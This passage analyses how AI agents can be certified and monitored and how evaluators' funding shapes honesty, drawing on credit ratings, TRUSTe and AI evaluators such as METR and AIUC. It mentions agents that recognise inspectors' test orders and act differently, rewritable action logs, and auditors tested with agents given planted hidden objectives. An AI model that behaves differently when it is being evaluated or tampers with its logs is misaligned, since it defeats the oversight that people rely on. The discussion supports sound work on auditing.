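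If the same lifetimes applied in the customs market, a 398-day certificate would still justify payment on its last day only if *h* were below about 1.7% a month. The limit would be 3.3% for a 200-day certificate and 14% for a 47-day one.

Renewing a web certificate costs almost nothing, because software can check that the applicant still controls the domain. Inspecting an agent is much more expensive. The inspection that cost 500 needed 30 wholesalers to pay for it, and they would all have to place their orders before the certificate expired. A supplier inspected every week would therefore need 30 new customers a week. It would need even more if we count the fact that a supplier that passed last week is already a safer choice than an unknown one, which makes confirming its pass worth less.

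Expiry also achieves nothing if the inspector renews without looking again, which is what American regulators accused the privacy-seal company TRUSTe of doing.

### Re-testing after a change

The inspector can make the certificate lapse whenever the agent changes, without waiting for an expiry date. Tuan and Sanyal propose a Trust Certificate that works this way. Its signature covers the hash of the agent's code, the version of its model, and the version of the ontology, and a change to any of the three invalidates the certificate. The ontology is a structured description of the industry's concepts and regulations, from which they generate the tests. The certificate also has a maximum age, and nobody can transfer it to another agent.

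Specifying the regulations in the certificate is a good idea. If the customs office revises its tariff codes, a supplier's agent may start making mistakes even though it hasn't changed, so a certificate for the old codes should lapse.

Tuan and Sanyal present these rules as design requirements but have not tested them, and they give no figure for the maximum age. Tuan founded the company whose platform they evaluate.

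Requiring a new inspection after every change is burdensome when software changes every week. If the inspector reruns 300 test orders after each change and someone spends two minutes checking each result, the checking takes ten hours a week, or 520 a year. This supports only the earlier bound of one failure in a hundred for orders like those in the test. Some owners would put off changes, including security fixes, to avoid the work.

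Exempting small changes is risky because a small edit can have a large effect. The rule that caused the trouble at the Vietnamese bank only dropped some accents. The inspector could more safely exempt particular parts of the agent, such as its greeting or invoice layout, if the owner can show that they don't affect the rest.

### Watching the agent at work

An inspector can also keep checking after she has issued the certificate, for example by placing one anonymous order a week with a supplier's agent. If the agent stops delivering altogether, she will find out within about a week. If its failure rate rises from 1% of orders to 5%, she will need 20 orders on average to see a failure, which takes nearly five months. Even then, one failure would be weak evidence that the agent had changed, because it also failed occasionally when she certified it. The method doesn't work if the owner can recognise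 her orders and treat them differently.

Records of real orders contain far more evidence. Nguyen and Husain's system keeps a signed log of each permitted action and the model that carried it out. Each entry contains the hash of the one before, so editing an old entry creates a mismatch. But deleting the latest entries creates no mismatch, and anyone with the organisation's signing key could rewrite the whole log. The owner should therefore send each entry to the inspector as soon as it is logged, although this also shows her much of the supplier's business.

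### Revocation, and whether anyone checks

When the inspector learns that something is wrong, she can revoke the certificate, but this works only if counterparts find out before they pay. Web browsers often missed revocations. A browser could check with the certificate authority that a certificate was still valid, but if no answer came, most browsers carried on, because otherwise a fault at the authority would have made thousands of sites unreachable. An attacker who controlled the connection could therefore block the check. The checks also revealed to the authority which sites people were visiting. Chrome stopped making them by default in 2012 and began to rely on a short list of revoked certificates that Google sends to the browser. Shorter certificate lifetimes are partly a response to these problems, since a missed revocation does less harm if the certificate expires in a few weeks.

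Nguyen and Husain did not build a way for ATI to distribute revocations. They tested what happens when an organisation refuses a partner it has already revoked, and the share of attacks stopped rose from 37% to 93%.

A purchasing agent is in a better position than a browser because it can wait. Delaying an order for customs documents by an hour does much less harm than losing 100, so the wholesaler's agent should withhold payment when the inspector can't be reached. However, this policy lets anyone who disables the inspector's server stop trade with all the suppliers she has certified.

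Web servers already use an arrangement that would reduce this problem. Each day, the supplier's agent would fetch a short signed statement from the inspector confirming that the certificate is still valid, and show it to every customer. The wholesaler wouldn't need to contact the inspector, so the inspector wouldn't learn who trades with whom. If the inspector's service went down for a few hours, it would do no harm as long as the last statement hadn't expired.

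Software can also use the daily statement to confirm, with very little effort, that the enclave still holds the files the inspector examined. She would need to repeat her own examination, which takes much more work, only when the files changed, someone published a new attack, her test orders went wrong, or the certificate reached its maximum age.

When a supplier rents its model, the daily check covers the instructions and the supplier's own software but not the weights. Some developers offer fixed, dated versions of their models as well as ones they update without notice. The inspector should insist on a dated version, repeat her saved prompts from time to time, and set the certificate to expire no later than the day the developer withdraws that version.

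## What happened when the inspected paid the inspector?

The customs inspector has been honest so far, if sometimes mistaken. But if the supplier pays her, she may earn more by pleasing suppliers than by failing them. Economists call it capture when an inspector's judgement comes to favour the interests of those she inspects. Credit rating agencies have worked under this pressure for half a century, and a company that sold privacy seals to websites is a second case.

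### How borrowers came to pay for their own ratings

John Moody published the first securities ratings in 1909, in a book about American railway bonds that he sold to investors. No law required anyone to use the ratings. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that they still changed bond yields, so investors evidently learned something from them.

In the 1970s the agencies began charging issuers, the companies and governments that borrow by selling bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974. Under this arrangement, called issuer-pays, the issuer chooses the agency and pays it. Nobody has settled why the agencies switched. One explanation is that photocopiers let investors share a ratings manual without buying it. Another is that issuers were willing to pay because they needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions.

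Regulators had used credit ratings since 1931, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a preliminary staff report from the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. From 1975, ratings also affected how much capital brokers had to hold. An investor might therefore want a highly rated bond whether or not he believed the rating.

### The mortgage ratings

A bank makes a mortgage security by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the repayments, divided into layers called tranches. The top tranche gets its money first, and the bottom one takes the first losses, so even a pool of risky loans can produce a fairly safe top tranche.

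Between 2000 and 2007, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and gave 90% of them, by value, its highest grade, Aaa. Its benchmark for that grade was an expected loss of less than $16 per $1 million over five years. Then house prices fell and borrowers defaulted. The commission's staff tracked the securities issued in 2006, including collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage tranches of other securities.

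| Issued in 2006, with Moody's original grade | Later downgraded | Missed some repayment of principal |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities, Aaa | about 80% | just under 10% |
| Mortgage securities, Baa (adequate) | over 90% | over 80% |
| CDOs, Aaa | over 90% | over 80% |
| CDOs, Baa | over 90% | over 90% |

Subprime securities are backed by loans to borrowers with weak credit. Levin (2010), who chaired a Senate inquiry that examined them, reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* that 93% of the AAA securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007 had fallen to junk status. Junk securities are rated below the grades considered suitable for cautious investors.

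The inquiry also published internal emails. One S&P analyst complained that a new version of the ratings model could have come out months earlier if the staff had not had to "massage" the figures for risky loans to protect the agency's market share. Another wrote that a particular CDO was unlikely to perform. Both agencies rated its top four tranches AAA in April 2007 and downgraded them six months later.

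Fees may also have discouraged the agencies from updating old ratings. In July 2006, S&P adopted a model that required 40% more protection against losses for BBB subprime securities. It applied the model to new securities but did not retest existing ones, which kept their ratings from the old model. Levin said retesting would probably have led to downgrades and angry issuers.

None of this proves that fees caused the collapse. The agencies had little data on the newer kinds of mortgage, and house prices in Moody's simulations rose by about 4% a year on average, so an honest agency could have made the same mistake. When a Merrill Lynch banker linked fees to ratings in an email, Moody's replied that it kept its analysis separate from its fees.

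### Shopping for a verdict

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. An issuer can approach several agencies and publish only the rating it likes best, which is called shopping. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp modelled this in 2009. Suppose a bond deserves a score of 70. If it is simple, three agencies might score it 69, 70 and 71, and the issuer gains one point by publishing the highest. If it is complex, the scores might be 55, 70 and 85, and the issuer gains 15. The agencies' errors cancel out on average, but investors never see the low scores. In this model investors don't correct for the selection, so an issuer has a reason to make its securities more complicated.

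In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 Moody's-rated tranches of structured securities that were downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. They found that CDO tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded. Issuers would have produced this pattern if they had shopped for ratings and hidden the other agencies' opinions, but Benmelech and Dlugosz call the evidence only suggestive.

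Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro (2012) modeled rating agencies that can inflate their ratings on purpose. In their model, an issuer pays only if it likes the rating, and some investors take ratings at face value. An agency weighs today's fee against the business it would lose if investors caught it. It inflates more when more investors are trusting and during booms, when there are few defaults to expose bad ratings. Adding a competitor can make matters worse, because an issuer that dislikes one agency's rating can go to the other. Private AI auditors would face the same pressure, as Scholl warns in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

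### Did the payer make the difference?

The best evidence comes from the years when Moody's had switched to charging bond issuers for ratings and S&P had not. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers in July 1974. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bonds can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

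The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a whole category. This lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, their measures of where S&P had more to gain or the issuer had more at stake.

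*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) offers a more favourable explanation. An issuer with a contract may show the agency information that it keeps from the public. Bonsall found that once issuers paid them, agencies predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to agencies still charging investors. On this account, S&P's ratings rose because it knew more. The pattern across bonds doesn't show which explanation is right, because weaker borrowers have the most to gain from a generous rating and also the most to explain in private. Both explanations may well be right. Either way, a fifth of a category on ordinary corporate bonds is a small distortion compared with what happened to mortgage securities.

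In a 2011 paper, Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied how competition affected credit ratings. Fitch, a smaller agency, had grown through mergers between 1997 and 2000, but it won more business in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and years by Fitch's market share. Where Fitch gained share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, which tracked bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well. Fitch didn't win customers at random, so something else about those industries may have contributed. The result goes against the usual expectation that a third competitor improves the product, but the customers in this market were the issuers, who wanted high ratings.

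Charging investors doesn't remove every conflict either, because an investor who already owns a bond would rather not see it downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that clients' positions bias the ratings they pay for, though less so when the rated company's investors are more sophisticated.

### Why a certifier may prefer to reveal little

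An inspector who never lies can still sell certificates that give buyers almost no information. In 1999 the economist Alessandro Lizzeri showed that, in certain markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard.

Suppose suppliers' work is worth anything from 0 to 100 to buyers, spread evenly. Each supplier knows what its own work is worth, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If the inspector measures every applicant and publishes the exact figure, her most profitable fee is 25. A supplier whose work is worth 50 can then sell it for 50 if inspected or 25 if not, because uninspected work is worth 25 on average. Only suppliers above 50 pay the fee, so the inspector earns an average of 12.5 per supplier in the market.

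Now suppose she certifies everyone who pays and publishes nothing else. If buyers assume that a supplier without a certificate is worthless, as they did at the end of the unravelling argument, a certificate raises a supplier's price from 0 to 50, so she can charge every supplier almost 50. She earns four times as much, and buyers learn nothing. If some suppliers' work did harm, certifying them would lower the price she could charge everyone else, so she would have a reason to set a minimum standard that excluded them, but no reason to set a higher one.

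Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but his certifiers carry out whatever rule they announce. The rating agencies' customers could push for a better grade under the same rule, so his result doesn't necessarily contradict Bolton and his co-authors.

### What honesty costs

If an unreliable supplier offers the inspector a bribe, she should refuse it if the business she would lose by accepting is worth more. Strausz (2004) showed in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* that, when certifiers depend on their reputation, honest certification therefore requires high prices, sometimes higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, and favours a single large certifier.

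A simplified version of the argument shows why. Let *B* be the bribe, *π* the inspector's yearly profit from honest work, *r* the interest rate, and *q* the chance that a bribe comes to light and ends her business. A profit of *π* every year from next year onwards is worth *π*/*r* today. She stays honest if

*B* ≤ *qπ*/*r*, or equivalently *π* ≥ *rB*/*q*.

In the customs market, a cheat with a certificate could take 100 from each of forty wholesalers, so it would pay up to 4,000 for a pass. At an interest rate of 10%, and if every bribe were discovered, the inspector would need a profit of 400 a year to make refusal worthwhile. With 20 inspections a year at a cost of 500 each, she would have to charge 520 per inspection. If only one bribe in ten were discovered, she would need a profit of 4,000 a year and would have to charge 700, which is more than the forty wholesalers together would pay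 (at most 678).

An inspector who did 200 inspections a year would need a profit of only 20 on each to stay honest, even with the same low chance of exposure. Inspectors with more business therefore have more reason to be honest, at least as long as bribes come one at a time. If an inspector could sell passes to many cheats before anyone noticed, the temptation would also grow with her business.

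Price competition undermines the arrangement. A rival who does 20 inspections a year at 510 each makes a profit of 200, which is too little to keep her honest even if every bribe is discovered. Suppliers who look only at the price will choose her anyway. Counterparts have good reason to distrust a cheap certificate.

### How corrupt an inspector can afford to be

So far, exposure has ended the inspector's business. But in the prepayment example, trade remains worthwhile and her certificate keeps some value unless she passes more than 66.5% of the cheats, so wholesalers might keep relying on her for a long time.

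| False-pass rate | Cheats passed beyond the honest 30 | Reliable share of certified suppliers | Wholesaler's gain per supplier inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest mistakes) | 0 | 95.7% | 16.95 |
| 30% | 60 | 88.1% | 10.95 |
| 50% | 120 | 81.6% | 4.95 |
| 66.5% | about 169 | 76.9% | 0 |

An inspector who sells 120 passes removes more than two-thirds of the value of her work, but the wholesaler still does better with her certificate than with no inspection. The wholesaler might also struggle to notice that she is selling passes. If it placed one order a month, each with a different certified supplier, it would lose its money on about two orders a year. Even with an honest inspector, it would lose its money on two or more orders in about one year out of eleven. Wholesalers who pooled their records would find out much sooner.

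More corruption can go unnoticed when more suppliers are reliable. If 90% of suppliers were reliable, the wholesaler would profit from paying certified suppliers even if the inspector passed every cheat. This is much like the boom in Bolton et al.'s model.

### TRUSTe's privacy seals

TRUSTe sold websites a seal to display beside a registration form or checkout, for up to $7,999 a year. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million other popular sites. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The software also installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

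| | Sites in sample | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

A certificate is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy applicants are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. On these figures, an untrustworthy site was 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have TRUSTe's seal, so a user who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms.

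TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected an earlier version of this finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims can be true, since an inspector can turn away some bad applicants and still attract more than her share of them. Edelman also wasn't measuring compliance with TRUSTe's rules, which covered privacy policies and did not restrict junk mail or bundled software. His result shows that the seal was a poor guide to things users cared about, but not that TRUSTe broke its own rules.

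TRUSTe's standards were low, roughly as Lizzeri's theory predicts. One of its requirements, a way to unsubscribe from emails, was already federal law. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman also cites a report that it had revoked only two certificates in ten years.

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive for years because users are slow to learn to ignore it, and the certifier still benefits from the reputation of its first members. None of the 28 sites TRUSTe certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He had no record of the sites' past behavior, so he judged the older lists by how the sites behaved later.

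BBBOnLine, whose seal did better, also charged its members up to $7,000 a year, so payment by the inspected doesn't by itself produce a bad certificate. BBBOnLine required membership of a local business bureau and examined applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' assessments of themselves. BBBOnLine's examinations were slow, however, and a backlog built up. It had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

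In November 2014 the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, accused TRUSTe of failing more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013 to carry out the annual review it had promised for certified companies. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its certification process. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing. According to *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the company said that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and involved clients with multi-year contracts. Those clients had already paid, so a review could bring TRUSTe more work, and perhaps a dispute with the client, but no more revenue.

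### The case for letting the inspected pay

Issuer-pays has advantages. When the supplier pays, the verdict can be public and every wholesaler can use it. If the wholesalers had to pay, each would prefer to wait for another to buy the verdict and share it, and perhaps nobody would buy it. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* finds that, for this reason, charging investors leads to too little information, and that charging issuers is efficient if they have to disclose the result but distorts the information if they don't.

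The fee can also keep cheats away. If an inspection costs a supplier 500 and a cheat has a 10% chance of passing, the cheat can expect 0.10 × 4,000 = 400 from its forty victims and won't apply. A reliable supplier with a 95% chance of passing and earnings of 20 per order can expect 0.95 × 40 × 20 = 760, so it will apply. It would even pay 700, the fee that kept the inspector honest but that the wholesalers couldn't afford. This depends on a strict inspector, because at a fee of 500 cheats start to apply once their chance of passing exceeds 12.5%.

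Defenders of the rating agencies relied most on reputation. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarises their argument that an agency's business depends so heavily on investors' confidence that no single fee could be worth risking it. But the people who award the ratings may have left by the time the loss arrives. A witness told Levin's inquiry that a banker had answered his questions about a deal with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

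Strausz's condition also depends on an inspector losing her future profits when counterparts discover what she has done. The largest rating agencies mostly kept theirs after they were exposed, perhaps because regulations and private contracts still required ratings and investors had few alternatives. Congress's 2010 financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, did little to change who pays for ratings, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported, and issuers still pay for most of them. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* argues that regulators' reliance on ratings probably distorted them more than the method of payment did. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for favorable ratings and that agencies inflate ratings to win business, but doubts that ratings would become more accurate just because issuers no longer chose and paid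 the agencies.

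## Who pays those who inspect AI agents, and what would keep them honest?

Hardly anyone yet makes a living inspecting small business agents like the customs supplier's. Most outside inspection so far has been of the leading developers' models, and the organisations that do it disagree about whether to take the developers' money.

### Donations and fees

METR, the non-profit that examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in, is funded by donations. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and according to its donations page, it also doesn't accept gifts from employees of the most advanced ones. It used to be less strict. In an undated post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR does accept what it calls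 "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a company withdrew them, METR's work would become more expensive.

Relying on donations may also tempt an inspector to slant its reports. People who fund an organisation that looks for catastrophic risks presumably think such risks are serious, so a long run of reassuring reports might hurt its fundraising. Nothing suggests that METR has slanted a report for this reason.

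Apollo Research charges the companies it works for, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair market rate, as in established industries. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules cover the current contract but can't stop a company that dislikes the result from hiring another evaluator next time.

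Some research groups fall in between. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists its paid commissions, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Publishing the list lets readers take the conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1, a certification for firms that sell AI agents, is the closest thing on the market to the customs supplier's certificate. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched it in 2025. The security specialist Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, describes more than 50 controls covering safety, security, reliability, accountability, privacy and effects on society. Certification involves a yearly audit and quarterly technical retests.

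AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes available. It also accredits the auditors who collect evidence and write the reports, and the vendor chooses one of them. Because the standard doesn't define "AI agent", the vendor also decides which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. Documents alone are enough evidence for some controls on safety and social effects.

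Zeltser reports Zack Korman's charge that this arrangement creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more vendors pass, because it can then sell them insurance. A slow or demanding auditor may lose the vendor to a quicker one. Zeltser says this competition has already damaged SOC 2, an older type of report on how service firms protect customers' data. He compares the arrangement to credit ratings paid for by the issuer.

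AIUC's founders reply that an insurer loses money when it certifies a bad agent. This is a better answer than the rating agencies had, because an insurer, like Diamond's bank, has its own money at stake. Underwriters Laboratories is a precedent. It began testing electrical goods in the 1890s with money from fire insurers, who paid when faulty wiring burned a building down.

### How much an insurer stands to lose

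The reply holds only to the extent that the insurer loses money when counterparts are harmed. Suppose an insurer examines a customs supplier and thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a cheat, which is far too high a risk for a wholesaler to pay it in advance. A cheat would take 100 from each of forty wholesalers, or 4,000 in all. The insurer would earn 600 in fees and premiums from this supplier, after the insurer's costs.

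If the policy reimburses the wholesalers in full, the insurer expects to pay out 2,000 and should refuse to certify the supplier. If the policy has a limit of 1,000, the insurer expects to pay out only 500, and makes 100 on average by certifying a supplier that has a 50% chance of stealing. The wholesalers then bear an expected loss of 1,500.

Even that may overstate what the insurer would pay. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, so the worst suppliers might cost the insurer nothing. A liability policy also pays only if the injured party makes a claim and the vendor is responsible, and few wholesalers would bother to claim for a loss of 100. If a vendor buys the certificate without the insurance, the insurer faces no claims from it.

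An insurer can also make money on a risky agent by charging a higher premium, but the wholesaler sees the same certificate whether the premium was high or low. The premium might well be more informative than the certificate. Before relying on an insurer's certificate, a counterpart should find out whether the policy covers its own losses, up to what limit, and with which exclusions. If the counterpart can claim directly for a supplier's failure to deliver, AIUC's reply becomes quite strong.

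### Losing access

An inspector who refuses fees from an agent's owner still depends on the owner for access. According to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator quoted in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, evaluators say they must be careful "because we want them to let us back in".

METR acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that this influenced the design of its risk report in early 2026. It offered participants a "silent exit", the option to withdraw without publicity. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth left when the findings looked bad. If one did, the effect would have been much like shopping for a favorable inspector. METR also removed some details that supported its main claims, and didn't always mark where it had done so. It sent companies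 a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval.

An inspector is under the most pressure when there are few owners to inspect. METR has run pilot risk assessments with five large developers, so losing one would remove a good part of its field. An inspector with 200 customs suppliers would be little affected by losing one. But she might still need help from the developer whose model many of them rent, which could give that developer a great deal of influence over her.

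In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to terms that reduce its influence over METR in some respects. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers and office space, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

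Other evaluators have weaker rights. CNA describes three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic, like OpenAI, still chooses who evaluates it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An inspector also depends on employees who explain the company's systems to her, and the company can dismiss those employees. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation of it.

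Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR (post quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He said OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, and added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

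In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three dismissed employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what their public letter covered, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI also told NPR, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

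*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal account republished by Hindustan Times, adds that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about its model designs. Its investigators found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to an outside researcher who had worked on METR's inquiry. He denies leaking anything. OpenAI said it had not approved this use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also said it did not object to Wang's access to the inbox as such.

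OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other employees from talking to inspectors. Korbak said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to them, and he wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. Such rules would also help employers when a leak is genuine, since they could point to the rule that somebody broke. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

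The three feared that OpenAI would use the affair to cut METR off. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot that embedded METR and Redwood Research staff to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

### Five possible payers

Each source of money gives the inspector someone different to please.

| Payer | Whom the inspector wants to please | Likely result |
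|---|---|---|
| Owner | An owner who can hire another inspector | Too many passes |
| Counterparts | Subscribers who feel the cost of every wrong pass | Too many fails, or no inspection |
| Platform | An operator that earns a commission on sales | Leniency towards popular agents |
| Insurer | An insurer that wants premiums and few claims | Neglect of harm the policy doesn't cover |
| Common pool or state | Whoever runs the pool or sets its budget | Political pressure, or little effort |

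A wholesaler that pays for verdicts notices when a certified supplier takes its 100, but it never learns that it missed a gain of 30 because the inspector wrongly failed an honest supplier. An inspector who wants to keep such customers will therefore tend to be too strict, which is bad for honest suppliers but less dangerous for the wholesaler than leniency would be.

The larger difficulty is getting counterparts to pay at all. In the customs market, forty wholesalers would each gain up to 16.95 from an inspection that costs 500. If all forty share the bill, each pays 12.50 and still gains. If the inspection instead goes ahead once thirty agree to pay 16.67 each, those thirty gain 0.28 apiece, while the other ten gain the full 16.95 once they hear the verdict. The arrangement works better if nobody pays unless all forty do, because no wholesaler can then get the verdict without paying, but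 this requires knowing in advance who the forty are.

Buyer-paid certification has another weakness even when a single buyer pays. *Certification and Market Transparency* (2017), by the economists Konrad Stahl and Roland Strausz, compares buyer-paid with seller-paid certification, assuming the certifier is always honest and accurate. Buyers use certification to check a seller they doubt, whereas sellers use it to show that they are good.

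Suppose a wholesaler can have any supplier checked for 10. A check saves it 100 if the supplier is a cheat and nothing otherwise, so it is worth buying only if at least one supplier in ten cheats. If checks drove the share of cheats below that, wholesalers would stop checking and cheats would return. So wholesalers will keep paying for checks only if some cheating persists. When suppliers pay instead, wholesalers avoid anyone without a certificate, and a cheat can't get one. An honest supplier buys one as long as it costs less than the profit from the sales it brings.

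Stahl and Strausz conclude that seller-paid certification gives buyers more information and leaves society better off. However, they assume that the certifier is honest, which excludes the problem that ruined the mortgage ratings. It would be useful to have sellers pay for inspection without letting them choose the inspector.

### The Gujarat experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a reform of this sort in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution each year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

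These audits were very unreliable. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit.

Working with the state's regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups of about the same size. One group kept the old system. In the other, they made several changes together:

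- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- they paid auditors from a central pool, at a fixed rate above the usual fee;
- they sent engineers to measure pollution again at a random sample of the plants;
- in the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied with the limits. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the reform did more than bring in better auditors. Pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with plants under the old system, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

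Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. It does show that auditors told the truth far more often when the plants could no longer choose or pay them and someone else might repeat their measurements.

### What would carry over to agents

Random assignment would be easy to copy. Each supplier could pay 500 into a common fund, which would pay a fixed fee to an inspector chosen by lot. Suppliers couldn't shop for a lenient inspector, and an inspector wouldn't lose her next job for failing a supplier. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

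An inspector with a guaranteed fee and no customers to impress might do as little as possible, so the fund would also need re-checks. In Gujarat, an engineer could measure a chimney's emissions fairly accurately at modest cost. An agent's work can sometimes be checked in a similar way, as when a customs office accepts or rejects a document.

If the fund could find out the truth about 20 suppliers that an inspector had passed, these re-checks would seriously deter inspectors from selling passes. An honest inspector who mistakenly passes 10% of cheats would have three or more cheats among the 20 only 5% of the time. An inspector who had sold enough passes to raise that rate to 50% would have three or more 74% of the time.

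If the fund has only a second inspector's opinion, the evidence is weaker. A second inspector who works independently and makes mistakes at the same rates as the honest inspector would disagree with three or more of the honest inspector's 20 passes about a quarter of the time, so three disagreements would no longer justify dismissing anyone.

Dispositions such as honesty are even harder to check, because the result can depend heavily on how the inspector sets up the test, as Slater and colleagues found. If one inspector finds an agent honest and another doesn't, the fund can't settle the disagreement with a physical measurement, as it could if they disagreed about a chimney's emissions.

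The fund could instead test the inspectors with agents whose faults it already knew. It would plant an objective in some agents, as AuditBench did, mix them with ordinary applicants, and count how many of the planted agents the inspector passed. Medical laboratories face a similar test when they receive samples whose contents the sender knows. An inspector who could recognise the planted agents would do well on them and be careless with the rest. Planted faults may also be easier to find than those that arise by themselves. Still, this is probably the nearest available substitute for the engineer's second visit.

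### Rules on independence

Written rules have so far focused on money. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial relationships with the companies they audit, and for a waiting period before people move between auditors and those companies. They also want standard terms of engagement, to make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and alternatives to having the audited company pay the fee. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in its AEF-1 standard.

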